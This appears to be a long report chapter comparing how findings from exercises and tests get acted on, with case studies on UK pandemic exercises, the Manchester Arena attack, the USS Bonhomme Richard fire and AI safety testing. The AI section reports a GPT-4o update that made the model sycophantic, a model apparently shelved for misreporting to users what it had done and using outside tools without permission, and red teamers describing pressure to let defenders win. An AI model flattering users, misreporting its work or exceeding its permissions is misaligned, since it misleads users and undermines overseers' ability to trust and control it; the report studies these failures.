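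These rules would have exposed the problems with Cygnus much sooner. The public would have had the report by January 2017, and Alice's 12 actions would have needed names beside them. But the flu board already had a work plan within six months of Cygnus, and it lacked pressure to complete it. Hallett's rule on exercises sets no deadline for finishing the actions. A separate recommendation calls for timetables and progress updates in reports to the legislatures, but governments would have to publish those reports only every three years. She also proposed an independent body to assess preparedness, which could tell ministers that work was late but could not order them to finish it.

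The government held its next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025, about nine years after Cygnus. Cygnus had also come about nine years after the exercise before it, Winter Willow, in 2007. The government described Pegasus as the largest pandemic simulation in British history, with every department taking part (Parallel Parliament, 2025). This time the disease was an invented enterovirus, a type of virus that usually causes mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Unlike Cygnus, Pegasus included the early stage of the pandemic. Its three main sessions, on September 18, October 9 and October 30, covered the emergence of the disease, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the damage, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025).

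A fourth phase, on recovery, was to follow in the summer of 2026. In January a minister told the House of Lords that the full report would come out "this winter", after that phase (Westminster Brief, *Exercise Pegasus 2025*). The three-month deadline would have fallen at the end of January 2026 if counted from the last autumn session, and by autumn 2026 even if counted from the summer recovery phase. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) nevertheless describes publication in winter 2026 as "in line with" the inquiry's recommendations.

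The government has a reasonable case for waiting until all the phases are over before publishing the full Pegasus report, and it has already used early results in a new pandemic strategy. It issued the strategy in March 2026 alongside its response to the inquiry's second report. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that about £1 billion of investment in health protection supports it. The strategy replaces the 2011 document that Public Health England had suggested reviewing nearly nine years earlier. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* still lists the full report as due in winter 2026, at least 13 months after the last autumn session. Until it is published, outsiders cannot check whether someone is responsible for acting on each finding.

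Some agencies have started to track their lessons more closely. The UK Health Security Agency, which took over Public Health England's work on infectious diseases, reports to its advisory board each year on lessons from incidents and exercises, including progress on the previous year's lessons (UKHSA (2025)). Scotland planned to introduce a central record of lessons in early 2026. It also promised a "cold case" review, in which officials will go through old debrief reports to check that the work was finished.

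## Greater Manchester's terrorism exercises before the 2017 Arena attack

In May 2016 the emergency services in Greater Manchester rehearsed their response to a terrorist attack on a shopping center. The police inspector in charge had too much to do, and fire and ambulance crews waited more than two hours for the police to call them forward. On May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena as a pop concert ended. The inspector in charge that night also had too much to do, and the first fire engine arrived two hours and five minutes after the explosion.

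The lessons from Exercise Cygnus at least went to a board, although it later stopped meeting. Greater Manchester Police (GMP) did not solve a much smaller problem, even though it was in a job the force controlled.

### One inspector in charge

Greater Manchester Police's force duty officer is the inspector who takes first command of a major incident, at any hour, until more senior officers can take over. If terrorists seem to be moving through an area and killing people, the duty officer can declare Operation Plato, the national police plan for such an attack. The police then divide the scene into zones. Only firearms officers may enter the hot zone, specialist fire and ambulance crews can work in the warm zone, and the cold zone is open to other responders. It was the duty officer's job to tell the other services that the police had declared Plato and where the zones were.

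The Manchester Arena Inquiry's chronology (2022) shows how quickly Inspector Dale Sexton's duties accumulated. He learned of the bombing at 22:34 and at once became both the tactical and the strategic commander. By 22:40 he had also taken both roles for the firearms operation. He declared Operation Plato at 22:47 and then had to set the zones, tell the other services and keep the declaration under review. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry, later recommended that duty officers should not have to deal with the media as well.

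It made sense to give one inspector so much authority because armed officers could not wait for orders from more senior officers. The senior officer who would take over tactical command heard about the attack at 22:39 and reached police headquarters at 23:10. The strategic commander heard at 22:52 and arrived at 23:15. Two armed response vehicles were at the scene by 22:41, and by 22:43 firearms officers were checking the room where the bomb had exploded. Saunders agreed that the response started well. But the inspector who had sent the armed police then also had to coordinate with three other organizations by telephone.

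### Two exercises and an inspection

The first well-documented warning was Exercise Winchester Accord, held at the Trafford Centre in May 2016. According to The Independent, planners had the Paris attacks of the previous November in mind, and the exercise simulated an attack by suicide bombers and gunmen.

Michael Lawlor, a fire service station manager, told the Manchester Arena inquiry that during a terrorism training exercise, the fire and ambulance services had expected the duty officer or a firearms commander to call them (Counter Terror Business, *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'*). The police did not call them forward for more than two hours. The inquiry also heard the exercise described as a "catastrophic failure" that would have led to more deaths in a real attack (Sky News, carried in Counter-IED Report's *Manchester Arena inquiry*).

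Saunders found that the police duty officer in the Winchester Accord exercise had been overwhelmed, particularly at the start. All three services took part, so each could see the problem and could have fixed its own part of it. The police could have given the duty officer more help, and the other services could have stopped relying on a call from somebody that busy. Saunders called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity", according to Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*.

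The services held debriefs after exercises, but Saunders concluded that these were less effective than they might have been and that the services did not always correct the faults they had identified.

Exercise Sherman followed in July and simulated an attack in the City Room, the foyer outside the Arena's main doors, where the bomber struck ten months later. Paul Greaney, the inquiry's lead lawyer, said that all the issues raised by the exercises came up again in some form on the night of the attack. GMP had a contingency plan for the Arena, but the British Transport Police, who patrolled the neighboring railway station and the City Room, did not know about it. GMP as an organization did not know that the concert was taking place.

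The third warning came in 2016 from the national police inspectorate, which was reviewing how well forces were prepared for a marauding attack. Ng (2021) reported in *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* that none of the unarmed officers in one GMP focus group knew about the plans or how to find them. Duty inspectors in another said they felt "ill-prepared".

The inspectorate warned that the duty officer might fail to complete some tasks, or do them in the wrong order, and would need "urgent help" in the early stages of an attack. GMP had acknowledged that the pressure on the officer would be a challenge but had not resolved it.

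In November an inspector, Andrew Buchan, passed this on to Assistant Chief Constable Catherine Hankinson in a "hot debrief", a spoken summary that lasted no more than an hour. He made no notes of the meeting and sent no follow-up letter. The national terrorism threat level was severe at the time.

This was the most useful of the three warnings because it identified the post, predicted how it would fail and specified what the officer needed. Hankinson was senior enough to act on it. But GMP received it only in conversation, so nobody in the force had a written recommendation to answer or a deadline for answering it. GMP could have written its own recommendation. By 2017 it was "well-aware" that a duty officer could become overwhelmed and had not taken adequate steps, according to the inquiry findings listed in Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’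 response to Manchester Arena bombing*.

### The night beside the exercise

The bomb exploded at 22:31. The table sets the failures in Winchester Accord beside what happened that night.

| Winchester Accord, May 2016 | Arena attack, May 22–23, 2017 |
|---|---|
| The duty officer was overwhelmed in the early stages | By 22:57 the duty officer was struggling with his different roles and hard to reach by phone |
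| Fire and ambulance commanders expected a call from the police that did not come | Sexton declared Operation Plato at 22:47. The fire service heard at 00:15 and the ambulance commander at headquarters at 00:18 |
| Firefighters waited more than two hours | The first fire engine arrived at 00:36 |
| Paramedics waited more than two hours | One paramedic entered the City Room at 22:53 and two more at 23:15. No others went in to treat the injured |

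The fire service's delay is the closest match. At 22:40 the duty liaison officer, Andrew Berry, told the control room to gather crews at Philips Park Fire Station instead of sending them to the Arena. One fire engine drove to Philips Park from Manchester Central Fire Station, where ambulances were gathering. Six of those ambulances left for the Arena at 23:06, and the first arrived about two minutes later. According to the Sky News report, firefighters stayed away because they could not get through to the police.

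British Transport Police could not get through either. Its duty inspector could not speak to Sexton. Its control room had no direct line to GMP, so staff had to dial 999 and queue with the public, This Is Lancashire reported.

Senior officers could have caught the omission. From about 23:15 the ambulance service's tactical commander, Annemarie Rooney, was at police headquarters, where her GMP counterpart told her that the attack was a suicide bombing, not a shooting. She did not learn about Operation Plato for another hour. By then a different officer had taken over as GMP's tactical commander. Almost all the senior commanders who testified said it was not their job to check that subordinates had done what they should have. Saunders thought such checks were necessary because at least two of the services had "single points of failure".

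The duty officer's silence does less to explain why so few paramedics went to the City Room. The first ambulance reached the station at 22:58, and many more followed. The ambulance service set up a treatment area on the station concourse. Its commanders, who did not know that Plato was in force, sent only three paramedics upstairs to the City Room. Police officers, Arena staff and members of the public carried the injured down on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables, although the ambulances had stretchers.

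Unprotected police officers were already working in the City Room, and the GMP commander there thought it was safe enough for other rescuers, but nobody asked him. Saunders wrote that the firefighters who testified were not afraid to go in and were angry and ashamed that they had not been there.

### The duty officer's own account

Sexton denied that he had been overwhelmed. He told the inquiry that he chose not to tell the other services about Plato because he feared they would then not send key responders into the City Room. But Saunders ruled that Sexton "simply had too much to do", as quoted in Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*.

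If Sexton kept quiet on purpose, having an assistant might not have changed anything, and the resemblance to the Winchester Accord exercise would be partly a coincidence.

His concern was reasonable, because a strict reading of the Plato rules could have forced unprotected rescuers to leave people who were bleeding to death. But the rules also let the police avoid this by deciding that the room was not a hot zone and telling everybody. Saunders found a "substantial failure" to do so at every level of GMP's armed command. A firearms commander described the scene as "warm going cold" to his fire and ambulance counterparts at 00:54, more than an hour after the last living casualty had left the City Room.

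Keeping quiet also did not bring many paramedics into the room, and it left the fire service without information it needed. A deliberate decision about Plato does not explain why people could not reach Sexton by phone either. The evidence that he had too much work is therefore strong, whatever his reasons for not making that call.

GMP at first gave a third version to Lord Kerslake, who led a review of the emergency response after the attack. The chief constable told him that GMP could show Sexton had told the other services about Plato, which was wrong. Saunders accepted that the chief constable was repeating what others had told him, but found the error "alarming" and hard to understand on so important a point. A review that accepted this version would have missed one of the main failures the exercise had predicted.

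### Who might have lived

Saunders considered each of the 22 deaths separately, with the help of medical experts. He concluded that John Atkinson would probably have survived if the emergency response had been better. He found only a "remote possibility" that a different rescue could have saved Saffie-Rose Roussos, a child, and conclusive evidence that none of the other 20 could have survived.

Atkinson spent 46 minutes in the City Room before rescuers carried him out on a makeshift stretcher at 23:17. He reached the treatment area at 23:24, went into an ambulance at 23:50 and left at midnight for the six-minute drive to the hospital. More firefighters and paramedics could have shortened the wait in the City Room, but the 36 minutes on the concourse and in the parked ambulance were mainly the ambulance service's responsibility. Saunders's finding is about the response as a whole, and it doesn't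 show that a less busy duty officer would have saved Atkinson.

The number of avoidable deaths also does not measure how the delay affected survivors. The attack physically injured 237 people and sent 111 to the hospital. Many of the injured lay in the City Room, hearing ambulance sirens and expecting help that did not arrive.

### Why the job stayed the same

Unlike the fire chief in the invented flood exercise, Greater Manchester Police did not need another organization's permission to reduce the duty officer's workload, because it wrote the Plato plan and employed the officer who had to carry it out. The force later admitted that it had not acted on what earlier exercises had shown about that workload.

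A lack of money may partly explain this. Saunders heard that public spending cuts had fallen disproportionately on big-city forces such as GMP, and keeping a second inspector on duty around the clock would have been expensive. But other measures would have cost little. GMP could have given the media calls to someone else, set up a phone line reserved for the other emergency services, or made a named colleague responsible for telling those services about Plato. It could also have asked people who had done the job to review the plan, as Saunders later recommended.

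A more important reason is that GMP faced no consequences when its duty officer failed in an exercise. The force could hold another exercise two months later, and a third after that, without changing the role. Under the 120-day rule for American nuclear exercises, GMP would have had to show by September 2016, eight months before the bombing, that its duty officer could call in the other services during an attack. The inspectorate's visit created no such pressure either, because Buchan did not ask for a written reply.

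The duty officer's workload was also easy to overlook between exercises. Terrorist attacks are rare, and an inspector who copes well with ordinary emergencies gives senior officers little reason to change the job. The exercises were the main evidence that an attack could make the job impossible.

### What changed, and what later exercises tested

The emergency services have since made several of the easier fixes. A shared radio channel now connects them and their control rooms at all times, according to *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*. During working hours, a fire service liaison officer sits with GMP's duty officer. At other times the services use a dedicated emergency phone line, Professional Security reported. The Arena bomb exploded at half past ten at night, so the liaison officer would not be present in a repeat of that attack.

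Neighboring Merseyside Police also changed the role. It merged the posts of force duty officer and force incident manager after a review in October 2023 and raised the combined job to the rank of chief inspector, according to *First Witness Statement of Andrew Alan Hughes* (Hughes, 2025). A chief inspector has more authority than an inspector, but the higher rank does not by itself reduce the number of tasks.

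Saunders made 149 recommendations and monitored progress on many of them himself, including those on GMP's Plato plan and the training of duty officers. He asked for updates after about three months and witness statements after six, and planned to question some of the witnesses in public in the summer of 2023. GMP had not faced deadlines like these after Winchester Accord.

Saunders's list of recommendations to monitor left out those that deal directly with lessons from exercises. In two of these, he asked the government to ensure that debriefs capture lessons and that changes follow, and in a third he asked local resilience forums to oversee the process. He chose to monitor areas where he expected substantial progress within the period, and said that the others also needed prompt attention. Even so, nobody had to answer to him for making sure that faults found in the next exercise were fixed,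 as the services did for the faults of 2017.

Later exercises have tested parts of the new arrangements. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service lists Exercise Connect, held in May 2021, in which its control room had to send out specialist crews without advance notice. Four classroom exercises on Operation Plato and other marauding attacks followed that summer, along with Exercise Halo, which dealt with a major incident at the Arena. The services also ran Exercise Cascade three times to practice passing the first report of an incident to one another.

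These exercises deal more directly with the missing calls than with the duty officer's workload. A classroom discussion cannot show whether one inspector can set zones, command armed officers and answer the phone at the same time. GMP could find out only by putting a duty officer through the first hour of an attack in real time, with every organization calling.

The best evidence so far comes from a real emergency, an October incident after the Arena attack in which the police declared Operation Plato. According to a separate timeline from Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service, the fire control room followed its revised instructions and sent crews to the scene and to an agreed meeting point.

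## USS Bonhomme Richard: fire drills failed fourteen times in a row

On Sunday, July 12, 2020, a fire broke out aboard USS *Bonhomme Richard*, an American amphibious assault ship under repair at Naval Base San Diego. It burned for more than four days and did so much damage that the Navy decommissioned the ship. The crew had held fire drills throughout the repairs. According to the Navy's investigators, the crew had taken too long to get water or foam onto the simulated fire in 14 consecutive drills.

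The emergency teams on the USS Bonhomme Richard were supposed to repeat the same short drill every 60 days, whereas Greater Manchester Police had only a few exercises in which to notice that its duty officer had too much to do. The scores from the ship's drills went into a Navy database, but consecutive failures did not delay any other work on board.

### The fire

The ship was 19 months into the work, which included $250 million of upgrades for carrying F-35B fighter jets, according to GAO's *Navy Ship Fires* (2023). The fullest account of the fire is the U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation Into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Fire* (2021), led by Vice Admiral Scott Conn. On the morning of the fire, 138 of the ship's more than 1,000 sailors were aboard. At about 8:00, smoke began rising from the lower vehicle storage area, which held fueled vehicles and stacked boxes of combustible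 material.

At least ten minutes passed before anyone sounded the alarm, partly because the officer of the deck wanted someone to investigate the smoke first. Sailors then looked for a hose on the deck above the fire, but the nearest fire station had none. At the next one, one hose was unavailable because of repair work and the other was missing its end. Nobody set fire boundaries by closing off and cooling the surrounding compartments to keep the fire from spreading.

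Firefighters from the base and then from the city came aboard, but they did not know the ship, and the city crews could not get a sailor to guide them. Their commanders ordered everyone off shortly after 10:30. A large explosion followed at 10:50, less than five minutes after the last firefighter had left. Nobody got water or foam onto the source of the fire that day.

The fire spread to 11 of the ship's 14 decks and caused more than $3 billion in damage. It injured at least 68 people but killed no one.

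### The twelve-minute standard

A fire in a closed compartment can grow beyond a small team's control within minutes, so the Navy's drill gives the attack team 12 minutes to start fighting it. In October 2018, shortly before the repairs began, outside trainers watched the crew respond to a simulated fire. The team missed the 12-minute limit and scored 69 percent, below the 80 percent needed to pass.

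During the repairs, each of the crew's emergency teams, which respond to fires while the ship is in port, had to hold a fire drill every 60 days, and the ship's own trainers graded it. The Navy's regional maintenance center graded a larger drill that the crew had to hold with shore firefighters every six months.

Conn reported 14 consecutive failures in his summary, and press reports such as Navy Times' *USS Bonhomme Richard fire spread wildly due to repeated failures, investigation finds* (2021) repeated the figure. He did not list the drills, but they are probably the October 2018 drill, the two larger drills of 2019, and 11 team drills that the crew failed between December 28, 2019, and February 22, 2020.

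If so, the run of failures ended before the day of the fire, although the summary implies that it lasted until then. Three teams passed in April 2020 and again in June, when they got full marks for starting within 12 minutes. These passes are weak evidence of readiness, since the crew graded its own drills and sailors mostly walked through them without breathing apparatus. A firmer figure than the fourteen straight failures is that 16 of the 37 team drills recorded in the year to June 2020 had failing scores.

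### How the drill became a ritual

The drills on the *Bonhomme Richard* turned into a ritual in stages, until a failing score changed nothing.

The ship was already behind on its drills. Its eight emergency teams, each drilling every 60 days, should have held at least 48 drills a year but held 37. The database listed only three teams, so nobody looking at it could tell that the other five were missing. Investigators had pointed out this flaw after a 2018 fire on another ship, USS *Oscar Austin*.

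The drills were undemanding. Every approved drill plan from July 2019 to June 2020 placed an ordinary fire in one of three sleeping areas, and several sailors said they walked through the drill beforehand at the exact spot. Nobody had practiced with the ship's foam system for more than a year. The teams came almost entirely from the engineering department, so most of the other sailors on duty were not involved. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, was supposed to lead the group that trained and graded the teams, but he attended none of the seven training sessions it held after he joined the ship. On the morning of the fire, six members of the emergency team did not know which job they had.

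The recording system was better designed. It marked a failed drill in red and did not count it toward the 60-day requirement, so the team was supposed to try again. Yet U.S. Navy investigators found no sign that anyone had scheduled extra drills after the 11 failures. Two of the teams had been marked red for 106 days by the time they passed in April.

The crew passed the larger drills despite missing the most important standard, speed, because it was only one of many items graded. In January 2019 the team took 14 minutes to reach the fire, and the maintenance center graded the drill satisfactory. In July the center gave a score of 95.83 percent, although its report recorded a time of 16 minutes and the attached timeline showed 23.

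Officials then treated those scores as proof that the crew was ready. The next large drill was due in November 2019, but the ship's fire safety council, a small group from the crew and the maintenance center, postponed it to February because of the "previous successful fire drills". In February the council postponed it again, partly because of the same scores. The Navy's rules did not let the council change how often drills took place. The pandemic then halted the large drills, and the crew never held this one. An AI developer would make a mistake similar to the council's if it skipped a safety test because an earlier model had passed.

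### Who saw the results

A chief petty officer entered the team scores in the database and briefed the officer in charge of firefighting and the executive officer. The captain and the executive officer told investigators they had not known about the 11 failures. The firefighting officer said he had told the captain, the executive officer and the chief engineer that the drills were poor. The chief engineer said he never received the critiques, which went straight to the captain and the executive officer.

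These accounts conflict, but the captain clearly had the authority to delay fueling the ship or moving sailors back aboard until every team had passed the fire drill. The ship took on more than 900,000 gallons of fuel in April 2020, and by July sailors were moving back aboard to live. The junior officer who had first complained about the drills was in charge of the ship on the morning of the fire, his first day in that role.

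Officials outside the ship could have ordered an independent check. But the training office at the Pacific surface force's headquarters did not track drills on ships under repair and relied on the squadron above the ship in the chain of command to do so. Nobody had given the squadron that duty in writing. The headquarters' head of ship maintenance, when asked who reviewed the emergency team drills, said he was "not really sure if anyone is". The rules also did not require outsiders to step in after a set number of failures. By contrast, an American county that seriously fails a nuclear exercise must show within 120 days that it has corrected the problem.

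Failing a large drill could have delayed the repairs. The surface force's firefighting officer said his predecessor had told him that, for this reason, ships were not allowed to fail. His account is secondhand, but it fits the figures. The San Diego maintenance center failed ships in only three of the 61 large drills it held between January 2016 and February 2020, and the last of those three ships did not repeat the drill.

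### The rules written after USS Miami

The Navy had lost a ship in similar circumstances eight years earlier. In May 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to a bag of rags on the submarine USS *Miami*, which was under repair in Maine. The fire burned for about ten hours and caused more than $700 million in damage, and the Navy retired the submarine ten years early.

A review panel made 99 recommendations, and in 2014 the Navy issued the 8010 Manual for preventing and fighting fires on ships under repair. The manual created the fire safety councils and required the larger drills. By September 2020, two months after the *Bonhomme Richard* burned, the Navy had marked 37 of the panel's 39 priority recommendations as complete.

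The panel recommended radios that would let the crew, the shipyard and outside firefighters talk to one another. An admiral closed the recommendation in April 2014 on the basis of a memo that read "all radios are in place". But in San Diego, the maintenance center kept its radios in a building ashore because they cost about $5,000 each, and planned to deliver them in an emergency. Those radios could not communicate with the ones used by the base and city fire departments. On the day of the fire, sailors used their own cell phones to communicate.

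Conn's team found that the center held only 31 of the 82 periodic drills it should have held between July 2018 and July 2020. The coordinator who organized many of them estimated that in about half the drills, somebody stood in for the base's fire department. The Navy had also issued the manual without funding its requirements, and officials had added wording that let managers weigh those requirements against cost and schedule. They deliberately left some requirements out of contracts with private shipyards to save money.

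Nuclear-powered ships in the Navy's own shipyards followed the manual more closely, and those yards also got tougher inspections. Large teams audited the yards three times from 2018 on and reported 54 significant problems. Five audits of the regional maintenance centers, done by one safety manager, sometimes with an assistant, found only five significant problems. The centers were unlikely to be ten times safer, so the lighter audits probably missed a lot.

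### What kept recurring

After the *Bonhomme Richard* fire, the U.S. Navy's *Major Fires Review* (2021) examined 14 major fires and one serious lapse in fire protection between 2008 and 2020. It found that 13 of these 15 events happened during maintenance and 11 outside normal working hours, when few sailors were aboard. Poor storage of flammable material had caused or worsened 60 percent of the fires. Training prepared crews for fires at sea but not for fires in port with only the duty section aboard.

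The review also concluded that the Navy lost lessons over time because it had no consistent way to collect and act on them. A board of senior officers was supposed to follow up on fires, but it met less and less often. After the fire on USS *Iwo Jima* in November 2019, the board's staff had trouble finding the final investigation report.

The Navy had very little data on smaller fires, which could have shown how often ships with the same weaknesses escaped a major one. GAO cited a Navy study which found that crews and shipyards had left about 92 percent of the fires in port in 2017 and 2018 out of the official reporting system. Some officials said entering a single incident in its replacement took two to four hours.

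In 2023, almost two years after the Navy's own review, GAO found that the Navy was still losing lessons. Some commands shared lessons by email, others in meetings or on separate websites, and no rule required commands to use the Navy's central database. Some officials thought that a lesson from one ship might not apply to any other. The Navy also had no service-wide measure of whether its fire training worked. GAO recommended that the Navy fix both problems and have one organization analyze the wider effects of fires, and the Navy agreed.

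### Broken equipment, divided command and arson

Better drills might have helped the crew fight the fire, even with the ship's equipment in poor condition. The crew had not kept up maintenance on 187 of the ship's 216 fire stations, and the three nearest the fire were unusable or had no hose attached. But the foam system was partly working. A button on the deck above the fire could probably have released foam over part of the burning area, and sailors could reach it until at least 10:00. None of the sailors investigators interviewed had thought of pressing it.

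A drill with the foam system would have taught sailors where the buttons were and shown which ones worked. Instead, the crew relied on maintenance records that falsely showed the checks as complete. A team in protective clothing could also have reached the fire in time to use a hose, since two sailors without such clothing got into the storage area more than 20 minutes after the first smoke.

Divided command also did a lot of harm. Many sailors stopped their own efforts because they assumed that the base's firefighters had taken over. The base's firefighters had hoses that did not fit the ship's, and they could not radio the city crews directly. Some of this was beyond the captain's control, but joint drills were supposed to expose such problems. The base's firefighters had last practiced aboard the ship in January 2019, more than 17 months before the fire.

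The *Oscar Austin* fire suggests that drills alone don't determine how a fire turns out. That ship was also overdue for a large drill, and the team that fought the fire had never drilled together during the repairs. The team still put the fire out and limited the damage by cooling the surrounding compartments, though it had a working temporary water supply.

The Navy's investigators treated the *Bonhomme Richard* fire as arson, and prosecutors charged a sailor. In September 2022, a year after the Navy completed its investigation, a military judge acquitted him. The verdict leaves open who or what started the fire, but it has little bearing on why the crew could not put it out, because a crew has to be ready for accidental fires as well as arson.

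### What the Navy changed

The day after the fire started, fleet commanders ordered every ship to check its equipment and test its duty crews. The surface force began inspecting ships without notice, which made it harder for crews to rehearse. By late November 2020, inspectors had visited 26 ships and reported substantial improvement. Ships that could not meet the minimum equipment rules now needed approval from the force's headquarters, not just the local fire safety council.

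In October 2021 the Navy announced plans to train crews for fires in port and raised the status of its safety center, according to Defense One's *Navy Seeks To Improve Firefighting After ‘Preventable’ Bonhomme Richard Disaster* (2021). It also set up a Learning to Action Board, which meets quarterly. Under the U.S. Navy's *Navy releases extensive Bonhomme Richard fire report, Major Fires Review* (2021), the board must check whether each change is still in force and works. After the *Miami* fire, by contrast, officials had closed recommendations once a manual or memo existed.

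GAO's list of major fires on ships under repair runs to the end of 2022 and has none after the *Bonhomme Richard*. Smaller fires in that period cost at least $669,000. The lack of major fires is encouraging, but the list also shows none for about as long, almost two and a half years, between October 2015 and March 2018, when many ships were not following the *Miami* rules.

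## AI safety testing: who acts on what testers find

The failing drill scores from the *Bonhomme Richard* did not delay anything. AI developers also have to decide whether a bad test result should delay a release, and they mostly decide alone. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though some of its testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company withdrew the update within days.

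### The checks before the GPT-4o update

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT ran on, made it sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when agreement could hurt them. The fullest account is OpenAI's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, a week after the update reached all users.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Training for each update included reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and appeals to users. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

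For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. This and several other changes had each looked like an improvement, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

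OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model comes across in conversation | Some found it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No reported failure |
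| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

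The user trial was a poor substitute because OpenAI had relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to judge it. A model that flattered people would probably do well in such a trial, so the good result was weak evidence that the update was sound.

### "Slightly off"

OpenAI's expert testers talk at length with each new model before launch, which staff informally call a "vibe check". Before one update, some testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these concerns against good test results. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

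In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought that the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials. That is fair for this launch, but it doesn't mean a tester's unease should always outweigh those results. OpenAI did not disclose how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out fine. If they had misgivings about most updates, a vague remark about this one would have been a weak warning.

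The remark was also hard to act on because "slightly off", like the vague recommendations that Savoia and colleagues found, identifies neither a fault nor a fix. But OpenAI could have asked the testers to work out what was bothering them. Waiting a week would probably have done little harm, because the company expected the update to be subtle and had not made a point of announcing it.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, connects the launch to a wider loss of caution at OpenAI. Nearly half of the company's researchers on the safety of highly advanced AI reportedly left in the months after it dissolved a safety team in May 2024. Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. The brief has no direct evidence that either change affected this update. More hours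 on the existing tests would probably not have helped, since none of them measured the problem.

### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon reported alarming replies. According to Georgetown Law, ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication.

By Sunday OpenAI could clearly see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions for every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could move this fast because it still had the old version and ran ChatGPT on its own systems.

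In the meantime, the public had in effect tested the update by using it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's behavior raised concerns about mental health, emotional reliance and risky behavior, but it did not estimate how many people the update had harmed.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability and made-up facts, as grounds to block a launch, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the user trials looked good.
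- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and improve its other automated tests and user trials.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before the general release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise was the most important. OpenAI already had some tests for deception and made-up facts, but had used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. Under HSEEP, a corrective action should have a deadline and a named person responsible for it, but OpenAI's promises had neither.

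### Which promises OpenAI kept

At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had made the changes. The company had published only general summaries and had not arranged an independent check.

OpenAI addressed part of this in August by including a sycophancy test in the system card for GPT-5, its next major model. The main chat version of GPT-5 scored about a third as high for sycophancy as the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores to train the model, so the improvement might hold only on the test. The company also reported a large drop in sycophancy in a sample of real conversations, which makes that less likely, but it made all these measurements itself.

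In September 2026, OpenAI had a chance to keep its promise about blocking launches. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but canceled the release after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but it did worse than the previous model in two areas. It sometimes misreported to users what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

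OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of deception, one of the problems it had listed in 2025 as grounds to block a launch. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the company wanted development to be safe both internally and when it shipped a model to users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The two decisions are not quite comparable, though. Astra did badly on tests of its behavior, while the warning about GPT-4o was an impression that good numbers seemed to contradict. The Astra decision shows that OpenAI will stop a launch over a poor test result, but not that it will keep its promise to stop one when testers feel uneasy. OpenAI also had more reason to be careful in 2026, after a summer of reports about AI systems across the industry going rogue. And one canceled release cannot show how many other models OpenAI released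 despite similar concerns.

The promise to give hands-on testers more weight is the hardest to check because outsiders rarely see disagreements inside the company unless something goes wrong.

### What red teamers told interviewers

OpenAI wrote the main account of its own mistake. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives a view from the people who do the testing. It is based on interviews with 17 people who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. All worked in China, ten of them at technology companies and most of the others at universities. Ren and colleagues found them through professional and social networks and asked them to suggest others. They coded the transcripts for recurring themes and identified three patterns that kept red teams from doing their job.

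They call the first "organizational resistance". Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described red teaming just before release. At that stage, fixing a serious problem is expensive and delays the product. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the defenders) win to save trouble later.

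Another contractor's team broke into the systems behind an AI weather product and paused the sensors connected to it. The weakness was in the basic design, and the defenders could not fix it. The team had also generated fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought they could use to promote the product on social media. Later the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The controllers of Millennium Challenge also made sure that the intended side won, but they had a better reason to intervene, because troops and aircraft were waiting for a live landing.

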